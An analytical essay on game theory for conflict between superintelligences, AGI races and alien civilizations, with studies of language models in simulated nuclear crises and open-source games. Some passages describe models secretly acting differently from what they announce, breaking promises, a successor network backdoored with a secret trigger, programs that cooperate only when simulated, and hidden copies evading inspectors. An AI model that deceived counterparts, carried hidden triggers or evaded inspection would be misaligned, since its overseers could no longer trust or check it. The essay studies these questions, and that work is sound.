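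Even a successful strike might kill people in the country it disarmed. If the aligned system counts those deaths as a loss of 50, the chance of success it needs rises from 99 per cent to about 99.5. If it counts them as a loss of more than 99, no chance of success is high enough to justify the strike. A ruthless government could exploit this by putting its missiles near its own cities.

More precise weapons reduce this problem. Press says that halving a warhead's typical miss distance lets an attacker destroy the same silo with an eighth of the explosive power. Detonating the warhead in the air also produces much less fallout, and an accurate enough attacker might not need nuclear weapons at all. An aligned superintelligence would probably prefer to disable the missiles without killing anyone.

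An adversary still couldn't assume that an aligned system would never attack. If the adversary was about to release an AI that would kill everyone, the system might value stopping the release at 100,000 instead of 100. It would then strike with only about a 9 per cent chance of success, even if it valued failure at −10,000.

### The suicide region

Tan writes mainly about the race to build artificial general intelligence, and he argues that the fear of catastrophe deters nobody from racing. In his model, π is the chance that the AI is safe, V is the prize for deploying a safe AI first, D is the harm each side suffers if the AI is unsafe, and I is a loss that only the leader bears. The state that deploys first gets πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the other gets −(1 − π)D. Both states face the same expected harm from a catastrophe, so that harm doesn't affect whether a state prefers to lead or follow.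 A state prefers to lead once V exceeds I/π.

With I = 1, π = 0.5 and D = 1,000, that happens at a prize of only 2, but a state would expect to gain from deploying only if the prize were above 1,002. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region, because competition makes both states willing to deploy an AI they expect to do them more harm than good. The region widens as the catastrophe gets worse. A state that trusts its own engineers has an even stronger reason to race. If its AI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has 50, deploying first reduces its expected loss from catastrophe by 100, so it would deploy even if the prize were worthless.

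Tan assumes that the loser of the race cannot retaliate, because the winner will dominate it in every way. But if the loser has a 10 per cent chance of retaliating against a winner whose AI works, and retaliation would reduce the winner's payoff by 1,000, the prize needed to make racing worthwhile rises from 2 to 102. Missile submarines could therefore discourage racing. Sabotage under MAIM could too, since the leader would suffer the damage.

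The model also assumes that if one state waits, the other will deploy. If waiting led the rival to wait as well, neither would suffer the catastrophe, and its size would again affect their choice. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) studied the choice states face before a race begins and found that mutual restraint can be stable if the danger of misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan's result applies to states that already believe the race can't be stopped.

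He suggests sharing the prize. If the follower receives 40 per cent of it, the leader's threshold in the example rises from 2 to 10, and with an equal split no prize is large enough to start a race. He also suggests that developers put down a deposit that they would forfeit if they deployed an AI without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice one side's loss from the catastrophe to make deployment as cautious as society would want, and he admits that nobody could pay that much.

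### Nuclear crises played by language models

Formulas like these assume that both sides weigh their risks carefully. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how three language models behave in a nuclear crisis. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, in 21 games totaling 329 turns.

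On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes the program simulated an accident by replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew.

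At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. In 76 per cent, at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic attack on the other's homeland. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
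| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had chosen a less extreme action that the accident rule escalated to all-out war. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing.

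GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This is relevant to the periods of vulnerability that Winter-Levy describes, because an AI that seems restrained in ordinary tests might behave differently if it thought its last chance to win was about to pass.

However, the results are weak evidence about real crises. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish every pattern, and that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the story. The rules also rewarded escalation, because the player who took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. A model could therefore use nuclear weapons to win the game without revealing how it would advise a government.

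Companies have also replaced all three models with stronger ones, and none of the three was close to superintelligent. Payne had no human players for comparison, but he cites a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues found language models significantly more aggressive than human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

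## Whether agreements between superintelligences would hold

The players in Payne's games could announce one move and then make another, because nothing held them to their word. Superintelligences might have better ways to bind themselves. If their promises were reliable, rivals that couldn't disarm each other could settle their conflict instead of relying on deterrence.

### Why rational parties fight

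Since some peaceful division is always better for both sides than war, Fearon had to explain why rational governments fight. His two main explanations are that each side has secrets and reasons to lie about them, and that neither can commit to keeping a bargain. He thought stakes that can't be divided mattered less. In 2006 the political scientist Robert Powell argued that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem too. Two states that both want a holy city could draw lots for it, but the loser might fight anyway.

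Superintelligences could settle disputes by drawing lots, and they might estimate each other's strength much better than human governments do. Shifts in power would be harder to handle. Suppose A and B both want something worth 1, and A would win a war for it with probability 0.7 today but only 0.3 next year, because B is growing faster. If each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, war is worth 0.6 to A today and 0.2 next year. B can promise to leave A with 0.65 permanently, but next year B will be strong enough to push A down to 0.2. A therefore attacks now, even though neither side has any secrets.

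Superintelligence A would have no reason to attack superintelligence B if B could rewrite itself so that it would keep a promise not to attack, and A could check that it had done so. Software might be able to do this, although people can't. An aligned system that obeys its owners would be harder to trust, because they could order it to break its word. A system that acted on its own values might also break a promise if that would save enough lives, and its rival would know this.

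### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how programs could be bound to commitments by reading each other's code. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
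| A defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Rational players both defect and get nothing. In Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a program that sees the other program's code before it chooses. If both submit a program that cooperates when the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, both get 2. This is a program equilibrium, because if either player switched to a different program, the other's program would defect and the player who switched would get at most 0. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that the same method can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent.

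Exact matching is fragile because an extra space in one program would make both defect. Two laboratories that had never communicated would be very unlikely to write identical code.

One way to loosen the requirement is to use proofs. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that the other will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two such programs will cooperate with each other if they search far enough. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem: if a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Here, the statement is that both programs cooperate. If a short enough proof existed, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true, so the proof exists. The programs' code doesn't have to match, and nobody can exploit them, because a sound proof system never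 proves that a defector will cooperate.

Small differences in design can still change whether two programs cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a reversed version of this program, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other if they search far enough for proofs, again because of Löb's theorem, even though it sounds more trusting. When it meets the stricter program, it cooperates and the stricter one defects, however long they both search.

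In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld published another approach, which replaces proof with simulation. His program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. If that probability is 1 per cent, two such programs will simulate each other about 100 levels deep on average before one cooperates unconditionally. Each level then copies the one below, so both cooperate. A program that always defects will exploit Oesterheld's in only about 1 per cent of games.

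Reading an arbitrary program is much harder than reading one written to be understood. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs could see each other's code. The top three ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. Superintelligences might read code far better, but a hostile one could also write code that is far harder to understand.

### Revealing a secret safely

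A party that shows its code to prove it will keep a promise may also reveal how to attack it. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) examines this problem with a model of two countries on the verge of war.

For example, suppose country 2 has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war if its army is strong and 30 per cent if it is weak. Country 1 thinks the two are equally likely, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the territory by fighting. Country 1 can offer half the territory, which country 2 will accept even if it is strong, or a fifth, which it will accept only if it is weak. The low offer leaves country 1 with 0.8 if country 2 is weak and a war worth 0.3 if it is strong, for an average of 0.55. That is more than the 0.5 it would keep by offering half, so it makes the low offer and there is an even chance of war.

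If country 2 is strong, it would like to prove its strength by letting inspectors in. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences, and an attack there would reduce its payoff by 0.2. After the inspection, country 1 would offer 0.5 and then attack the weak point, leaving country 2 with 0.3. War is worth 0.5 to country 2, so it keeps the inspectors out and fights.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional. Country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has already bound itself to offer a strong opponent 0.6 and not to exploit the weak point. Country 1 then keeps 0.4, which is better than a war worth 0.3. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, with conditional commitments and disclosures like these, the parties can reach any efficient outcome that leaves each of them at least as well off as if the others had united to punish it.

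Conditions would be unnecessary if country 2 could prove its strength without exposing the weak point. It would do so whenever it was strong, so country 1 would take a refusal as a sign of weakness. But an AI might be unable to show a rival its intentions without also revealing its vulnerabilities, if its neural network holds both in the same set of numbers.

The parties also have to exchange information without either one reading the other's secrets and then backing out. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both AIs in a secure box, where the copies could inspect each other and report only what both sides had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to leak anything else, the box would delete its contents. Both sides would have to trust the box. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor today's AI systems have the abilities their theorem requires, and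 that developers working separately might build systems that can't understand each other's commitments.

### Agreeing on what is fair and what is likely

Reliable commitments can sustain many peace agreements, so the parties still have to choose one. Suppose A has committed to accepting no less than 0.7 of the territory, because it considers that fair, and B has committed to accepting no less than 0.35. Their demands add up to 1.05, which is 0.05 more than the whole territory, so they will go to war. If each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the territory by fighting, their total loss will be 0.2, four times the amount in dispute.

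*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* illustrates the problem with a repeated game of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way but a collision is worst for both. One fair rule is to take turns, which in the paper's example gives one player an average payoff of 1.75 and the other 0.5. Another is to equalize their payoffs, which means choosing one outcome 12 times for every 7 times they choose the other. Either rule avoids collisions if both players follow it, but players who follow different rules may collide.

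Differences in what the two sides believe can be just as dangerous. Suppose a rival threatens an aligned system with a loss of 100 unless it hands over resources worth 20. The system doesn't know whether the rival has really bound itself to carry out the threat, so it will give in only if it thinks the chance of that is above 20 per cent. The rival guesses that the system puts the chance at 30 per cent, so it binds itself and makes the threat. But the system puts the chance at 10 per cent and refuses. The rival then carries out a threat it would not have made if it had known what the system believed.

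Developers could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance how their systems should calculate such probabilities from shared evidence. Averaging the two systems' own estimates wouldn't work, because the target of a threat would gain by claiming not to believe it. One reader objected that developers who could coordinate so closely might as well build a single system. But the essay also considers a looser arrangement, in which developers agree only on procedures for the most dangerous encounters.

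### Commitment races

The ability to make commitments can also cause a war. In 2019 Kokotajlo described a "commitment race", in which each side tries to bind itself first so that the other has to adapt. In the game of Chicken, the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins if the other driver sees it. If both throw away their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Fearon's example can be turned into a race like this. War is worth 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B, and without prior commitments they would agree on 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Suppose A can bind itself to refuse anything below 0.79, and B can bind itself to refuse anything below 0.39.

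| | B stays flexible | B binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.61, 0.39 |
| A binds itself | 0.79, 0.21 | War: 0.60, 0.20 |

A side that binds itself gains 0.09 if the other stays flexible and loses 0.01 if the other binds itself too. Binding itself is therefore worthwhile unless the other side is more than 90 per cent likely to do the same. In the equilibrium where both sides follow the same strategy, each binds itself with probability 0.9, and the chance of war is 81 per cent.

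Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily help, because an agent that thinks for longer may discover that its rival has already made a commitment, and have to give way. It therefore has a reason to commit early, before it understands the situation well. It could announce that it will never reward a rival for committing first, but that announcement is also a commitment, and the rival may have acted before hearing it.

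Extortion works similarly. If an extortionist gains 20 units of value when a threat succeeds and loses 1 when it has to carry out a failed one, making threats is worthwhile as long as the target gives in more than about 5 per cent of the time. To deter threats, a target would need an almost perfect reputation for refusing. An aligned system would struggle to earn one if a single refusal could lead to a million deaths.

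"When Would AGIs Engage in Conflict?" (Clifton et al., 2022) distinguishes agents that cannot cooperate from agents that can but have no incentive to. An extortionist, for example, may be able to be fully transparent but prefer to leave its victims uncertain. Better tools for making agreements would solve only the inability to cooperate.

### Making a failed bargain less destructive

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have proposed a partial remedy called a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds however the negotiations would otherwise have gone, so the parties can adopt it without agreeing on what is fair or predicting who will give way.

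Suppose two governments have AI representatives negotiate for them, and each representative can insist on its demand or yield.

| Representatives' choices | Ordinary payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 2 each | 2 each |
| One insists, the other yields | 4 and 1 | 4 and 1 |
| Both insist | War: −10 each | Harmless contest: −1 each |

Before the talks, the governments agree to replace war with a contest that wastes some money but kills nobody. They also instruct their representatives to treat losing that money as being as bad as war. The representatives face the same choices as before, so they should behave in the same way. If both representatives would have insisted 20 per cent of the time, each side's average loss from these clashes falls from 2 to 0.2. The governments don't need to know the 20 per cent figure to see that the agreement will help.

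If two governments agree that their representatives will settle a dispute by a contest instead of a war, either government could gain by secretly telling its representative how little harm the contest would really do, because the representative would then insist on its demands more often. The agreement is safe only if each side can check the instructions given to the other's representative. Someone also has to stop the loser from starting a real war.

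### Checking the code, the copies and the successor

A government can publish one program and run another. Special chips could help by signing a record of the software they load, but the other side would have to trust whoever made the chips. DiGiovanni and Clifton list this among the practical obstacles to program equilibrium. Their simulation-based programs must also be unable to tell whether they are being simulated, since a program that could tell might cooperate in the simulation and defect in reality.

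Duclaux and colleagues prove that reading a rival's program achieves nothing if both sides can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees. The only stable outcomes in which each side chooses a single program are then those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Their example is testing a program on a list of inputs, which leaves its owner free to make it do anything on other inputs.

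Partial transparency may be enough if it reveals the right things. Duclaux and colleagues ran simulations with eight simple programs that received imperfect information about their opponents. When the programs required 80 per cent confidence before cooperating, information that removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about who the opponent was led only to mutual defection, but at 48 per cent every simulated population came to cooperate. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency. The exact threshold depends on the programs and payoffs, so it is little guide to real AI systems. Still, the result shows how a small loss of transparency could destroy an agreement that had seemed secure.

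Even perfect knowledge of one program doesn't rule out a hidden copy of another. A rival could let its official system sign the treaty and keep an older version, with its old goals, on a secret computer. If there were 1,000 possible hiding places and inspectors could search 900 of them, a single copy would have a 10 per cent chance of escaping detection. If there were ten copies, inspectors would have only about a 35 per cent chance of finding them all, but they would almost certainly find at least one and expose the cheating. A cheater that wanted to avoid suspicion would therefore hide very few. The other side might do better to limit what a hidden copy could accomplish, by tracking chips, factories and weapons.

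A value merger also raises the question of whether the successor is faithful to both sides. Dai was optimistic about checking this, but if the two sides train a neural network as their successor, one of them might teach it to change its behaviour when it receives a secret 20-digit number. Testing every number at a million a second would take about three million years, so the other side would have to understand the network's internal workings. A weaker AI might be unable to do that if a stronger one had designed the trick.

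The parties could transfer their resources in stages, so that a party that discovered a trick early would not lose everything. This would expose a careless cheat, but a successor designed to betray one side would wait until after the last transfer.

### Experiments with language models

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave when they can make agreements or read each other's code. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off. The models always defected when they played once with no way to make agreements. Capable models cooperated most when they could use contracts that required payments for certain actions, or mediators that could choose a player's move for it. Repeated play also helped, but much less when the models kept changing partners.

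A contract can work even between selfish players. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. If a contract makes a lone defector pay the other player 2, the defector ends up with 1, less than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation. The game enforces this payment automatically, but two superintelligences would have no court above them to enforce a contract unless they built one.

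Unenforced promises seem much less reliable. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models easily break public promises out of self-interest. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a test in which models negotiate their own contracts, in forms ranging from formal notation to ordinary language. This is closer to what rival superintelligences would have to do, since nobody else could write their treaty.

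*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether models could understand a program's strategy from its code. The researchers gave 12 models 239 programs for playing the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones. Newer models would probably do better. However, nobody wrote these programs to deceive a reader, and an error rate of one in eight would be unacceptable for a treaty that both sides could sign only once.

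The researchers also had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other and revise them over ten rounds. They told some copies to deceive their opponents when it helped, but those copies did not do much better than their opponents. The programs relied on reading each other's code mainly in the first round. After that, the copies mostly adapted to what their opponents had done in earlier rounds. Superintelligences deciding whether to merge would have no record of earlier mergers to learn from.

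Glass replaced code with plain-English descriptions of strategies. In each game, one player controlled a prize of 60 and could share it equally or keep it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decided what the player in control would do. Of the nine strategies, the best was to share with anyone who would share in return. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. Glass's scoring rule made each extra unit of the prize worth less than the one before, so receiving one share made up for giving away about five.

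Two of the more principled strategies took from each other, although both would have gained from sharing. They did so because one refused to share with anyone who was generous to exploiters, and the other refused to share with anyone who would take from an innocent player. Glass chose all nine strategies himself, so the ranking might change with a different set.

He had in mind a first meeting between two civilizations, one far more advanced than the other. The stronger one might treat the weaker one fairly if it expected an even stronger civilization to judge it later by the same rule. But in his game players always follow their written strategies, and nobody could check whether a civilization light-years away does.

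## Whether finding one neighbour justifies striking it

A civilization that finds another one light-years away may be unable to ask it for a promise. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, argue that two civilizations could not learn each other's languages just by exchanging signals. People learn an unknown language by watching how its speakers use it, for example by hearing the same word whenever a rabbit runs past. A radio message comes without that context, and replies would be too slow to supply it. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis think this failure to communicate could lead both sides into a Hobbesian trap.

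### Why war can be the safer choice

Naudé's aliens strike because they gain by it, but in a Hobbesian trap, fear alone is enough to make one side attack. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis start from a game about the Cold War in which war is the risk-dominant outcome, meaning roughly that a player does better by attacking if it thinks the other is equally likely to attack or hold back. They then extend the reasoning informally to contact between civilizations.

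Ou's *Dark Forest Theory* gives a formula for the payoffs of striking and waiting. Suppose a strike destroys its target 70 per cent of the time. If it fails, the target discovers the attacker and strikes back with the same chance of success. Destruction counts as a loss of 100, and launching a strike as a loss of 1. A civilization that strikes first loses 0.3 × 0.7 × 100 + 1 = 22 on average, while one that waits and is struck first loses 70.

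| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −70, −22 |
| A strikes | −22, −70 | −22, −22 |

Peace is better for both sides, and neither has any reason to strike if it is sure that the other will wait. But A does better by striking if it thinks there is more than a 31 per cent chance (22/70) that B will strike. If it thinks the chance is 50 per cent, it loses 35 on average by waiting and only 22 by striking. If strikes succeeded only 30 per cent of the time, A would still lose 22 by striking, but it would lose only 30 by waiting if B struck. Striking would then be better for A only if it thought there was more than a 73 per cent chance of an attack.

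Ou also shows that if each side's estimate of a strike's chance of success has a small error, both will tend to make the risk-dominant choice. If a tenth of civilizations are hostile regardless of what others do, striking is the risk-dominant choice when a strike has more than about a 45 per cent chance of success.

The table assumes that A's strike lands before B has launched one. This is a strong assumption over interstellar distances, because a strike can't stop another already on its way. If both sides launched at about the same time, each would lose 71, one more than by waiting, and the case for striking would disappear.

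Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis say it might be premature to conclude that humanity should strike first. They worry more about publicizing a civilization's location, which they consider dangerous because anyone who knew the location could contact the civilization fairly easily.

A civilization might be able to show goodwill without a shared language. Ou suggests sacrifices such as giving away technology or irreversibly disarming. A sacrifice like this shows goodwill only if a hostile civilization would be unwilling to make it as a deception. But a hostile civilization might be willing to give up more than a peaceful one for its neighbour's trust, because that trust could give it time to prepare an attack.

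### Reasoning about the other side's reasoning

Thinking more carefully about the neighbour might make either side calmer or more afraid. Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, tested this with two simulated civilizations. Each civilization's technology advances slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and more advanced civilizations can see and attack farther away. At each step, a randomly chosen civilization can attack, hide or do nothing. If the attacker is stronger and the target is within range, the attack always succeeds and sends the victim back to the start of its development. Hiding makes a civilization look less advanced than it is.

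The simulation has three levels of reasoning. A level 0 civilization acts at random, a level 1 civilization assumes its neighbour acts at random, and a level 2 civilization assumes its neighbour reasons at level 1. "Higher-order" reasoning means level 2, where a civilization has to consider what its neighbour believes.

A civilization loses 1 point if it is destroyed. A selfish civilization loses nothing by attacking, while a mildly moral one loses 0.1 because it would rather not destroy others. In long runs with selfish civilizations, about a quarter of all actions were attacks. These mostly came from a strong civilization repeatedly hitting a very weak one. The strong one attacked on about half its turns and gained and lost nothing by it. Kuusela and Roy nonetheless conclude that selfish civilizations always create a warlike universe.

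Kuusela and Roy then studied a strong civilization that expects a weaker neighbour to overtake it. They calculated the strong civilization's best action under different assumptions about that neighbour.

| What the strong civilization assumes about its neighbour | If the strong one is selfish | If the strong one is mildly moral |
|---|---|---|
| It acts at random | Always attacks | Attacks more often the surer it is that the neighbour will overtake it |
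| It reasons and has the same values | Always attacks | Never attacks |
| It reasons, but has a 50 per cent chance of being selfish | Not tested | Attacks up to about 23 per cent of the time |

Thinking harder made the mildly moral civilization more peaceful when it knew its neighbour's values. A neighbour that acts at random might attack for no reason once it is stronger, but one that reasons has nothing to gain by attacking a civilization that can no longer threaten it. Attacks returned when the strong civilization doubted its neighbour's values. The weaker civilization also chose to hide in 30 to 50 per cent of cases instead of almost never.

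Doubt about values caused these attacks, so the paper's title overstates the role of higher-order reasoning. The 23 per cent figure also has a margin of error of nearly 25 percentage points, so the true frequency could be very low.

An aligned superintelligence would probably count the destruction of another civilization as a loss much greater than 0.1. If it considered that loss half as bad as its own destruction, then, ignoring delays, it would attack only to avoid more than a 50 per cent chance of being destroyed. A selfish neighbour that was about to overtake it could still pose that much risk.

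Kuusela and Roy assume that the two civilizations know each other's locations, can't communicate, and can observe and attack without delay. They would like to see models with more civilizations, including models in which nobody knows who else exists.

### What one neighbour suggests about the rest

Six years after his paper with Olsson-Yaouzis, Jebari gave a reason why a crowded galaxy might be safer. In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, he and Asker (2024) argue that finding one civilization nearby would suggest that there are many unseen others. Suppose astronomers think civilizations are equally likely to be common or rare, and the chance of finding one nearby is 50 per cent if they are common and one in a thousand if they are rare. Finding one would raise the odds that civilizations are common from even to 500 to 1.

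If there are many civilizations nearby and none has attacked Earth, something may be restraining them. A civilization that believed this would expect its new neighbour to be restrained too. Under the payoffs in the table, neither side strikes as long as each thinks the other's chance of striking is below 31 per cent.

Jebari and Asker don't say what keeps civilizations from attacking each other, and the answer matters to a civilization deciding whether to strike. If interstellar attacks are impossible, the civilization can't strike its neighbour and has no reason to fear it. If others punish attackers, striking would be suicidal. If the other civilizations happen to be kind, their kindness is weaker evidence about how a new neighbour will behave.

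Earth's survival is also weaker evidence of restraint than it seems. Other civilizations may not have noticed Earth yet, so their inaction so far doesn't show that they would leave it alone after contact. And only surviving civilizations can look back on their own history, so even in a violent galaxy, any civilization that did so would find that nobody had destroyed it.

Navarro and Pereau, in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, analyse games based on Liu's novels. In one of them, several civilizations have discovered the same planet. Each wants someone to destroy it but would prefer not to spend its own resources on the attack. Economists call this a volunteer's dilemma.

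Suppose a civilization loses a tenth as much by attacking as each civilization gains from the planet's destruction. In the equilibrium where all potential attackers follow the same strategy, each of two has a 90 per cent chance of launching, so the chance that at least one does is 99 per cent. If there are a hundred, each has only about a 2 per cent chance of launching, but the chance that at least one does is still about 90 per cent.

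This is a problem for Hanson's suggestion that potential attackers might all lie in wait for one another. Each is less likely to strike if it can leave the attack to another, but that does little to protect the victim. The victim would be safe if attacking did the attacker more harm than good, for example by exposing it to destruction. The presence of many civilizations therefore protects the victim much more by making attacks dangerous than by letting each civilization leave the attack to others.

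In another of Navarro and Pereau's games, the weaker of two civilizations can deter a much stronger neighbour by threatening to reveal both their positions to the rest of the universe, which would lead to the destruction of both. The threat works only if others are listening and would attack. A superintelligence that wanted to disarm such a civilization would have to destroy every transmitter before one sent a message, much like having to destroy every missile in a nuclear arsenal.

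### Two simulated universes

In one of Ou's simulations, 100 civilizations live at random positions, and each inherits a tendency to broadcast or hide, and to strike the civilizations it finds or leave them alone. A tenth of them are hostile and always strike. Signals and strikes travel at the speed of light, and strikes succeed 70 per cent of the time. A failed strike provokes retaliation, and any strike may reveal the attacker's position to everyone. Survivors' offspring replace the dead and usually behave like their parents.

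Hiding spread in all twelve runs, and the share of broadcasters fell from 70 per cent to at most 5. But striking fell to at most 2 per cent of civilizations that weren't hostile. Striking is the safer choice under Ou's own two-player formula when strikes succeed this often. The results differ because the formula assumes that the two civilizations have found each other. In the simulation, a civilization that struck usually killed one that hadn't found it, so it risked retaliation and exposure without removing an immediate threat. Striking survived only when 30 per cent of civilizations were hostile, strikes succeeded 95 per cent of the time and no other civilization could see them.

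In Ou's other simulation, civilizations grow, sometimes make sudden technological leaps, learn from the attacks they observe, and calculate whether to strike instead of inheriting that decision. In the results below, a civilization's "size" means its level of capability.

| Size of the civilization found | How often a non-hostile civilization strikes it |
|---|---|
| At least five times smaller | 68% |
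| Two to five times smaller | 60% |
| About equal | 1% |
| Larger | 0% |

Typically, 36 per cent of discoveries led to a strike, and the share was 37 per cent when there were no hostile civilizations. Only about 13 per cent of new civilizations survived for 100 steps. Strong civilizations destroyed weak ones because they lost almost nothing by striking. When Ou made the loss from a strike a hundred times as large, or 5 per cent of the loss from extinction, the share of discoveries that led to a strike fell to 1 per cent. When each strike instead had a 60 per cent chance of exposing the attacker to everyone else, the share fell to 14 per cent.

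Ou calls these simulations illustrations rather than evidence about the universe. They suggest that an advanced civilization is more dangerous to its weakest neighbours than to its equals, which would be bad for humanity if it is a newcomer. But they leave out alliances, which might protect weaker civilizations.

### When an unseen agent might act

In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, a September 2026 preprint, the University of Utah computer scientist Harvey Dam examines what a civilization can conclude if it never knows whether its list of neighbours is complete. Dam compares sixteen treatments of the decision to strike. Ten, including those by Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis and by Kuusela and Roy, assume a known set of players. Others, including Yu and Janne Korhonen, had argued in words that an attacker should worry about witnesses it hasn't detected. Dam chose the sixteen himself and says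 the count can't be generalized to the literature as a whole.

In his model, a civilization has found a neighbour and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. The civilization wants to survive for as many time steps as possible. An agent it hasn't seen may attack it, help it or strike the neighbour, possibly in response to what the civilization does.

Dam's main example is as favourable to striking as possible, because the neighbour is certain to attack. The civilization has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each step if nobody attacks it. The neighbour's attacks begin in the second step and succeed 99 per cent of the time. The civilization can strike immediately, and its strikes succeed 90 per cent of the time. Dam counts the steps that begin with the civilization still in existence.

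| | Chance of existing at the start of step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Expected number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 1 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 2.63 |
| Do neither | 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 1.91 |

If no one else is present, striking is better than doing neither by about 0.72 steps. This can change if an unseen agent would destroy the neighbour before it could attack, then protect the civilization if it had kept the peace or destroy it if it had struck. In the extreme case, striking gives 1.9 steps and doing neither gives 2.8. If the civilization thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of such an agent, striking is still slightly better, at 2.34 steps against 2.26. At 50 per cent, doing neither is better, at 2.35 against 2.26.

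The general rule is that striking remains the better choice, whatever the unseen agents may be like, as long as the probability that one of them acts is no higher than

m/(m + a(n − 1)),

where m is the advantage of striking if no unseen agent acts, a is the chance of surviving a step without an attack, and n is the number of steps after the first. The term a(n − 1) is the most that an unseen agent could turn the comparison against striking.

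| Steps after the first | Advantage of striking if no unseen agent acts | Most an unseen agent could cost the striker | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.445 |
| 6 | 2.98 | 4.5 | 0.398 |
| 200 | 7.29 | 179.1 | 0.039 |

The threshold falls because even a civilization that has destroyed its enemy faces a 10 per cent chance of dying from other causes in each step. Striking can therefore gain it at most about 7.3 steps, while a powerful friend might keep it alive for all 200. The drop to 0.039 depends entirely on that possibility. If no unseen agent would help, the thresholds are 0.471, 0.473 and 0.474.

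Past the threshold, the case for striking can no longer rest on the neighbour alone and needs some assumption about how unseen agents behave. A civilization that thought it 90 per cent likely that an unseen agent would act could still have good reason to strike if it expected that agent to attack it either way.

Unseen agents can even make striking more attractive. In another of Dam's examples, a strong hostile agent can attack only once, and it values attacking the civilization at 0.891 and its best alternative at 0.847. If the civilization strikes its neighbour, which was never going to attack, it reveals itself to a much weaker hostile agent, which attacks first. Because the weaker agent might already have destroyed the civilization, the value of the strong agent's attack falls to 0.803, and it chooses the alternative. The civilization expects to last 4.87 of seven steps if it strikes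 and only 1.97 if it does nothing.

The threshold doesn't apply if the civilization knows that every other choice would destroy it, since striking can't be worse. If all unseen agents are too far away to respond soon, the threshold rises. Over six steps after the first, the threshold rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if no response can arrive before the fifth. If a step lasts 20 years, that means nobody else is within 50 light-years. If no unseen agent could respond during the period that matters and none would help, the civilization can sometimes be certain that striking is at least as good as doing neither. But it can't rule out having overlooked someone nearby.

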